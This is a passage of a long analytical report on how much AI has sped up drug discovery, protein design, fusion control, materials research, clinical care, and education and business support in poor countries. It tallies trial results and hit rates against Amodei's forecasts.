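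By 2025 the group had moved from ranking existing compounds to designing new ones. Their programs generated more than 36 million candidates. Of the candidates that were made, one reduced gonorrhoea infections in mice and another reduced infections with the hospital bacterium MRSA. For gonorrhoea, the researchers asked chemical suppliers to make 80 promising designs, but the suppliers could make only two.

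All of these compounds still have to go through trials in people, and someone has to pay for those trials. New antibiotics earn little because doctors hold them in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, and better AI would not change that.

Proteins can also be drugs, and they often work by attaching to another protein that drives a disease and blocking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing such proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes for five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the proteins, and 35 attached to their targets. In other tests, the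 models rewrote parts of antibodies that already worked.

| Task | Tested | Worked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick antibiotics from existing drugs and candidates (2020) | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| Pick antibiotics from 107 million compounds (2020) | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Design new antibiotics (2025) | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Design new proteins that attach to a target (2026) | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| Rewrite the binding loops of small antibodies (2026) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
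| Rewrite pieces of antibody drugs (2026) | 272 | 179 | 66% |

"Worked" means that an antibiotic stopped bacteria growing in a dish or that a protein attached to its target. The rates in the last two rows are high because the task was easier, as the original antibodies already attached to their targets.

An 11% success rate for new proteins is good by older standards. *Latent-X* (2025), a paper on a rival design model, puts the success rate of screening random compounds below 1%. The first computer-designed proteins of this kind required testing ten thousand or more designs, while recent methods require testing tens or hundreds. This supports one of Amodei's main claims, that better thinking can reduce the number of experiments.

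It is less clear that the thinking requires a frontier model. RFdiffusion, a specialised program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had a hit rate of 19% in its original paper (凤凰网), though on a different set of targets. Its latest version designs proteins atom by atom. *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* (张, 2026) reports that one resulting enzyme broke down a toxic organophosphate and another cut a protein fragment linked to a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the body. Such tools would remain in use during a pause in training general models.

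But general models can improve specialised ones. In Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), an internal Claude model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. The speedup matters for small laboratories because an earlier demonstration allowed Claude up to $10,000 of computing for each target.

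OpenAI's 35 proteins bound their intended targets, but nearly all the testing is still ahead. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the later tests: whether each protein leaves other targets alone, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. In its breakdown by target, three of the five targets, IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1, account for 31 of the 35 hits. Doctors already prescribe antibody drugs against all three. The experiment was a sensible test of the method, but patients had no pressing need for another molecule that attaches to VEGF-A.

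### AI that proposes the hypothesis

Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can choose research questions as well as design molecules. The strongest example from 2026 is Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents that Google built on its Gemini model. The agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and improve the winners over further rounds. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes one project that used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Laboratory tests on cells confirmed new candidates and combinations of drugs that worked better together.

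Expert scientists guided the system and chose which of its ideas to test, so a high success rate would reflect their judgement as well as the system's and would be little evidence about the untested ideas. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish also don't help patients. But these are existing drugs with known safety records, so trials in patients could begin sooner than for a new molecule.

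Another Co-Scientist result became famous in 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, but had not yet published this. Given the question, Co-Scientist ranked that answer first within two days. It was helped by access to the team's 2023 paper on how the DNA takes viral tails, but the remaining step was still a real one, and people had been slow to take it. The result is good evidence for Amodei's view that some discoveries only require someone to connect known facts, though Co-Scientist did not do the years of experiments that produced those facts.

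In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery closer to Amodei's favourite example. About 950 Claude agents searched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and found a group of enzymes next to repeating sequences that resemble CRISPR. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave only high-level direction. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

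Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. CRISPR was at the same stage in the late 1980s. If AI and human researchers can turn the enzymes into a useful tool in three years, rather than the 25 that CRISPR took, that will be the best evidence so far for a tenfold acceleration. Failure would be only weak evidence against it, because most unusual sequences will never become gene editors.

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has automated more of the research cycle. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how the group's robot scientist, Eve, now uses language models and automated reasoning to propose hypotheses about brewer's yeast, design experiments and interpret the results. Yeast is a good place to start because it is cheap, grows fast and can be tested without harming anyone, advantages that research on human patients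 lacks.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The most common experimental machine is the tokamak, which uses magnets to hold a ring of extremely hot gas, called a plasma, away from the machine's walls. The plasma shifts within thousandths of a second, so a computer has to adjust the magnets constantly.

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed that a neural network could control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained it by trial and error in a simulator, then let it run all 19 magnetic coils. The network held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate blobs at once, which nobody had done on that machine. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Princeton built a system to keep the plasma from tearing in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It predicted tears up to 300 milliseconds ahead,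 then changed the heating and the plasma's shape to prevent them.

In fusion, the equations for a plasma's position and shape are good enough that an AI controller can do most of its learning in a simulator, whereas nobody can simulate a patient. But unlike a mathematical proof, the controller must finally be tested on a physical machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In October 2025 DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak near Boston called SPARC, which should produce more energy from fusion than goes into heating its plasma. DeepMind's simulator, TORAX, lets the engineers try out ways of running SPARC before it is built, and the partners hope that AI will learn to get the most power out of it without damaging its walls.

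In January 2026 the company expected to switch SPARC on in 2027, so the partnership has no success rate to report yet. Good control could save months of adjustment once the machine runs, but it won't manufacture the magnets or identify wall materials that survive years of neutron bombardment, and a power station will need both. Plasma controllers are small, specialised networks, so slower progress in general AI would hardly affect them. It could affect the engineering around them if future general models turn out to be much better at designing power stations.

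### New materials and batteries

Better batteries and solar cells depend on better materials, and two papers in 2023 seemed to show that AI had transformed the search for them. One described GNoME, a DeepMind model that predicts whether a crystal would be stable or break down into other compounds. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals, of which DeepMind considered about 380,000 the most stable. Experimenters elsewhere had already made 736 of them. This was good evidence that the predictions were accurate, but those experimenters had not needed GNoME to find the crystals.

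Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists in Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 380,000 predicted materials and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained rare radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that other researchers had made. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a discovery. A list of stable crystals narrows the search for useful materials. DeepMind picked out 528 that might conduct lithium ions in a battery, but researchers still have to make them and measure how well they conduct, how long they last and what they cost.

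The other paper came from the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays, while AI chose the recipes and interpreted the results. The laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. A group including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the products was new. They thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the AI had probably mistaken a known material with randomly mixed atoms for a new one with ordered atoms.

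Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that an expert could analyse the data better, but said the purpose had been to show what a laboratory can do without people. The robots did well in that respect. The weak step was interpreting the X-rays, which is mental work that more capable AI ought to do better.

In work announced in 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and conventional simulations to cut 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in less than a week. Chemists made one of them, a solid that carries charge inside the battery and could need up to 70% less lithium than existing designs. Within nine months the team had a working prototype that could power a light bulb. A commercial battery must also survive thousands of charges and be cheap to manufacture, and a faster search for materials does little to shorten the tests of durability and manufacturing.

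### The study that MIT disavowed

In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had seemed to supply the missing evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in late 2024 by an MIT doctoral student in economics, claimed that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, one team after another, in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. Before MIT disavowed the paper, two eminent economists there, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised it, and newspapers had reported its findings.

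In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research asked the two economists questions about the work that they could not answer, and they took the matter to MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive where the student had posted it. MIT did not publish its detailed findings, citing student privacy.

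The paper was persuasive partly because it measured something many people wanted to know, the effect of AI on a whole laboratory from first idea to product. Its numbers were believable, and outsiders had no data to check. By contrast, Palgrave and Schoop could correct the A-Lab within weeks because its X-ray patterns were public, and anyone can check a Lean proof by computer. Claims that AI has made a company's researchers more productive usually rest on records that only the company can see, so they deserve less trust until someone independent has examined those records.

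### From the laboratory to the patient

Mao and Yan report that about 90% of the molecules that enter human testing fail. They attribute 50% to 60% of Phase 2 failures to drugs that didn't work and another 30% to safety problems. Most of the drugs that didn't work had presumably attached to their targets in the laboratory, but researchers were wrong to expect that this would help against the disease.

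Suppose that 100 molecules enter human testing and 90 fail, about 50 of them because they don't work. AI that designs tighter-binding molecules would prevent few of those 50 failures, but AI that understood disease well enough to choose the right target could prevent many more. If it prevented half, and those drugs proved safe, the number of successful drugs would rise from 10 to 35 with no extra trials. That would be worth far more than a better hit rate in lab tests, and choosing targets is also where more capable AI could add most to existing specialised tools. Tests in cells and mice can't show whether AI has learned to choose targets that well, because the drugs that failed in patients had looked promising in those tests too.

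## Trials in patients: drugs found with AI, and AI in the clinic

In mid-November 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A few have reached Phase 3 or later. For most of these, AI helped design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. AI also chose the target for rentosertib, so its trials come closest to testing the skill that experiments on cells and mice can't measure.

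### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the scarring. In late 2019 the company Insilico Medicine used its software to rank proteins that might drive the disease, combining data from scarred tissue with scientific papers and patents. It chose TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to one of the trial's lead investigators. A second program then designed molecules to block TNIK.

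The company tested the drug in a Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to take a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The main purpose was to check safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. They also measured how much air each patient could blow out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL on placebo.

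Any rise is striking in a disease where lung capacity normally falls. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL, so the real effect could be large or barely noticeable. Only 67% of the top-dose group completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). If the patients who stopped were doing badly, the average overstates the drug's benefit. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug that can also harm the liver.

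Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. The first Phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 centres in China will receive rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. The trial should show whether the drug slows or reverses the loss of lung capacity, but it is probably too small to show whether patients live longer.

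### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

The drug nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The larger trial enrolled 1,108 people (RTTNews, *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*). Between a quarter and a third of patients had completely clear skin, and more than 90% of those who responded still benefited at week 60, according to the medical news site AJMC (2026). Until now, patients have generally needed injections to get results like these. The most common side effects were colds, other respiratory infections and acne (AJMC, 2025).

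Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Approval would probably revive a dispute over whether AI discovered the drug. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion. But its research president, Peter Tummino, told a trade journal that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Nimbus had assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations of how tightly a molecule will bind.

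The target was not a new discovery either. Sotyktu, which zasocitinib beat in the head-to-head trial, also blocks TYK2 and has been on the market since 2022. By then, according to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had been working on its own TYK2 drug for a decade. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can help produce a better pill against a known target, but poor evidence for Amodei's forecast, which depends on AI making discoveries in biology quickly.

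The company Generate Biomedicines used AI to make GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. Doctors already prescribe another antibody against the same target. Two Phase 3 trials of GB-0895, each planned for 786 people, should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

In cancer, too, most progress still comes from older methods. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, reviewed progress against four proteins that drug developers had long thought impossible to target. They concluded that laboratory work and classical computing had been decisive in every case, and that generative AI had not yet contributed to an approved or clinically successful drug against any of the four.

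### Drugs that failed

Several AI drugs have already failed in people, including some whose targets AI had proposed:

| Drug | Disease | What computers contributed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Design of the molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 (2022) |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Choice of target | Safe, but missed its goals for itch and inflammation (2023) |
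| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Choice of target | A marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Match between a known compound and the disease | Safe, but little evidence of benefit (dropped 2025) |
| SGR-2921 | Leukaemia | Physics-based design | Two patients died from the treatment (2025) |

DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Its makers finished the early research in less than 12 months, compared with the typical 4.5 years, but the drug failed, so patients did not benefit from the faster research.

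REC-994 is the most useful comparison for rentosertib. In its Phase 2 trial, the malformations shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo, which looked promising. But Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) noted that the trial gave little evidence that the drug worked, and the developer, Recursion, dropped it in May 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm the difference. Rentosertib's gain in lung capacity comes from a similarly small trial and could disappear in the same way.

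Another Recursion drug, REC-4881, is doing better. It is meant to treat an inherited disease in which hundreds or thousands of growths appear in the bowel, some of which become cancerous. Recursion licensed the existing compound from Takeda after AI suggested that it might help. PharmaVoice reports that the growths shrank by a median of 43% in about three months, but IntuitionLabs notes that this figure comes from 12 patients, all of whom knew they were taking the drug. Among the cases here where AI chose the target or matched a drug to a disease, three drugs have failed and two have shown promising early results.

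### Success rates by phase

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first systematic count. Among drugs from companies built around AI, 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase 1 (88%) and 4 of 10 in Phase 2.

How impressive this is depends on the comparison. The data firm PitchBook puts the industry's normal success rates at 40% to 65% in Phase 1 and 29% in Phase 2, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports. The FDA's guide gives about 70% and 33%, which makes the advantage in Phase 1 much smaller. The Phase 2 result could easily be luck. If ten ordinary drugs each had a 29% chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time.

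Newer figures show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small drug companies' AI projects with similar projects that didn't use AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI projects succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few projects had finished Phase 3 to compare. The researchers checked that each project had used AI, which makes their sample more trustworthy but small.

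In the broadest recent count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues found 117 treatments from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. The study was for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs' summary of it, 60 of the treatments had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. A completed trial can have a bad result, so these figures are not success rates. The Phase 2 figure is small mostly because the treatments entered trials so recently.

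AI could help in Phase 1 and not in Phase 2 because the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mainly shows whether the body absorbs and tolerates a drug. Chemists have data on these properties for many thousands of earlier compounds, so software can learn to design molecules that have them. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether blocking the target helps against the disease, and there is far less data on that. Jayatunga and colleagues read the high Phase 1 success rate as a sign that AI is good at making drug-like molecules. PitchBook suggested that it might reflect better choice of targets, but this is hard to believe because Phase 1 barely tests the target.

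Roland reports that the largest group of projects used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that was already known. Their Phase 2 results therefore reflect how well human scientists choose targets more than how well AI does. Only a minority of projects have used AI to choose the target, so the ordinary Phase 2 success rate doesn't show that AI is bad at it.

If Phase 1 success rose from 70% to 88% and later success rates didn't change, the same number of candidates would produce a quarter more approved drugs. That gain would be small compared with what better targets could bring.

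Even the Phase 1 advantage may be smaller than it appears. A drug usually counts as successful when its developer moves it to the next phase, and a small company with one drug and impatient investors has strong reasons to move it forward. Companies also decide whether to describe a drug as AI-discovered, and may be less likely to do so after it fails.

These figures also all describe old AI. A drug that finished Phase 2 by 2025 typically came from software written around 2020 or earlier, before general-purpose language models could do useful biology. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, conclude that AI has sped up early research but that a drug entering trials still has only about an 8% to 12% chance of approval. They are probably right about the drugs tested so far. Today's models could be much better at choosing targets, but nobody will know from patient trials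 for several years.

### How much time AI has saved

Since no AI drug has full approval, the time saved between an idea and an approved treatment can only be projected. Rentosertib has the clearest timeline, much of which the company laid out in July, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 |
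| First tests in people | By mid-2022 |
| First patient in Phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins Phase 3 | November 2028 (planned) |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (planned) |

If everything goes well, the whole process will take almost 11 years. Insilico says it normally needs 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for safety tests, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. If those figures are right, AI saved one to three years, which would make the whole process roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. IntuitionLabs found no independent study that confirms such claims across companies.

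After the design stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic," says Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients. Insilico expects to need 26 months to recruit 320 people, more than twice as long as each will take the drug. More hospitals or better ways of finding eligible patients could shorten this step, and current AI could help search medical records. Fifteen months also passed between the publication of the Phase 2a results and the first dose in Phase 3.

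The rest of the industry has the same problem. A successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials got longer in 2025 and the gaps between them grew by three months. According to Roland, total development time is back at its longest of the past decade. The industry as a whole has therefore lost time in the later stages, though companies may have saved some with AI at the start.

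Zasocitinib is a good test of Amodei's argument that better drugs would need much smaller trials, because its effect is very large. A trial of about 30 patients would usually be enough to detect a difference between 70% and 12%. Takeda still enrolled 1,108 people in one trial alone, because it wanted to compare the drug with an existing pill and look for side effects. Finding side effects takes many patients however well a drug works. One that harms one patient in 500 would probably not appear in a trial of 100. Regulators might reasonably accept that uncertainty for a deadly disease with no good treatment, but few people would accept it for psoriasis.

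Well-funded companies have also had delays. Google's parent company set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's predictions into drugs, and the firm raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By mid-2026 it had not announced a drug or treated a patient. Demis Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, first expected human trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. A one-year delay is short for drug development, but it is a reason for some caution about his forecast that AI could help cure all disease within about ten years.

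### What regulators have changed

Regulators have begun to shorten the parts of the process they control. Since a December 2022 change in US law, companies no longer have to test a drug on animals before giving it to people if they have other good evidence that it is safe. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace many animal tests of antibodies with computer models and tests on human cells. Both changes affect work before Phase 1, so they would not shorten the average of 10.5 years that follows.

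In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities. The agency aims to review these drugs in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. That would save the few companies that receive a voucher 8 to 11 months, or 6% to 9% of the time from Phase 1 to approval.

The FDA's leaders went further in February 2026, when they wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the normal requirement would become one good pivotal trial plus supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two trials. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so the change saves more money than time, but it could save time where patients are scarce. Generate has to find nearly 1,600 people with severe asthma for its two trials. If the same hospitals recruited for a single trial of 786, they might fill it in about half the time.

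The FDA has also drafted guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI officer, according to Roland. Such steps may speed up paperwork. None of these reforms requires more capable AI, so governments could continue them during a pause.

### AI in hospitals and surgeries

AI can also help patients without a new drug, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software first scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

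The radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore cover cancers found between screenings, many of which the earlier scan had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain this difference, but the trial showed that women were no worse off with fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Nobody yet knows whether using AI will reduce deaths.

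The software in MASAI is a specialised image reader that predates chatbots, so it doesn't depend on more capable models. Most women who would benefit from it are waiting for their health service to adopt it.

The evidence on language models is less encouraging. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, and a comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Many of those using a model left out important details when describing the problem, or failed to pick the right answer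 from the several it suggested.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar among American doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone did far better than either group. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and invented cases. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But a model's score in a medical exam is a bad guide to how much it helps the person using it.

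One way around this problem is to let AI act without a doctor. Utah already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new ones, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI treats only acne and can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review its decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample. These checks are a sensible way to catch common mistakes, but they can't rule out rare ones. Even if doctors found no serious error in the first 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as six in every thousand patients.

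## Poverty: field experiments in poor countries and the arithmetic of growth

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. It is also short of teachers and farm advisers. An AI that gives decent advice for a few cents could do more good in Nairobi than in London. Since 2023, researchers have tested such tools in clinics, schools, small firms and villages. These trials can't measure the effect on a whole country's growth, though growth is how most people have escaped extreme poverty.

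### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In early 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if nothing seems wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers have to read the red warnings but can ignore the advice.

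*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers with and without the program, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. Most of the team worked for Penda or OpenAI. A bigger problem is that the program also prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

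A randomised trial in the same clinics then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the comparison group. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and only 9% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. At best, the program prevented about 13 failures per 1,000 patients, and it may have prevented none.

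The trial did repeat the earlier finding about quality of care. Reviewers more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI, but there was no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

The effect on patients was probably small because treatment rarely failed in either group, which left few failures for even perfect advice to prevent, and because officers ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of them. Following every warning would also have caused some harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from a tool that 16 Kenyan clinics used in 2024, probably the first version of AI Consult. They found harmful advice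 in 7.8% of visits, and more than half of it ended up in the final record. In 8.0% of visits, the tool fully removed a risk that had been in the officer's own notes.

The AI cost 4 cents per patient in the randomised trial, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. That saving may cover the cost of computing even if nobody recovers sooner. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays, and Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend theirs.

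### Pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The results in schools are better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial at nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils of about 15 could volunteer for twelve after-school English sessions in June and July 2024, and a lottery decided who got a place. Those who did worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher kept them on task. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the pupils without a place on a final test of English, computers and AI, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The gain was 0.24 on English alone and 0.21 on the school's own English exam. The median gain in education trials in poor and middle-income countries is 0.10.

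De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and calculate that the programme delivers 3.2 such years for every $100. These figures imply a cost of roughly $50 to $60 per pupil. The comparison with schooling also implies that pupils in these schools normally improve by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the "two years" reflects how slowly they normally learn as much as it reflects the effect of the AI.

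The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room. Many pupils also dropped out, and only 64% of those with a place and 50% of the others took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers corrected for this, but it fell to 0.16 without the largest school. World Bank staff later checked the calculations for the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), but nobody has repeated the trial.

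The closest thing to a repeat is a trial in Sierra Leone, which avoided the problem of extra lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in about half of their normal lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The others had ordinary lessons, and all the teachers received the same training. The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

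De Simone and colleagues also cite a trial in Ghana in which an hour a week with an AI maths tutor on a phone raised scores by 0.36. AI tutoring has therefore raised test scores in three West African trials, which used different tools and covered two subjects. These trials don't show whether the pupils will earn more as adults. A trial in Türkiye found that AI can also harm learning if pupils use it to get answers instead of explanations.

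Stronger pupils gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Google estimated that a pupil one standard deviation above the average in maths gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Teachers reported that some pupils struggled with reading and with the devices, and a more capable model would not fix these problems by itself.

### Business owners in Kenya

Weaker users did even worse in a trial of business advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as fast-food shops and poultry farms. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The adviser cost a few dollars per owner, whereas most training courses cost hundreds. The researchers tracked sales and profits for two months.

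On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median, sales and profits rose by about 15%, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the other owners, sales and profits fell by nearly 10%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different parts of it to follow. The researchers had first thought that the weaker owners asked harder questions, but they dropped this explanation in the published version. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* adds that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out. A better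 model might give fewer bad suggestions, so progress in AI could plausibly reduce this harm.

Nobody has yet repeated the result. In June, Anderson (2026) registered a similar trial, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, with entrepreneurs in Kampala. The Kenyan sample also does not represent the very poor well, because the median business owner was 26 and had a college degree.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

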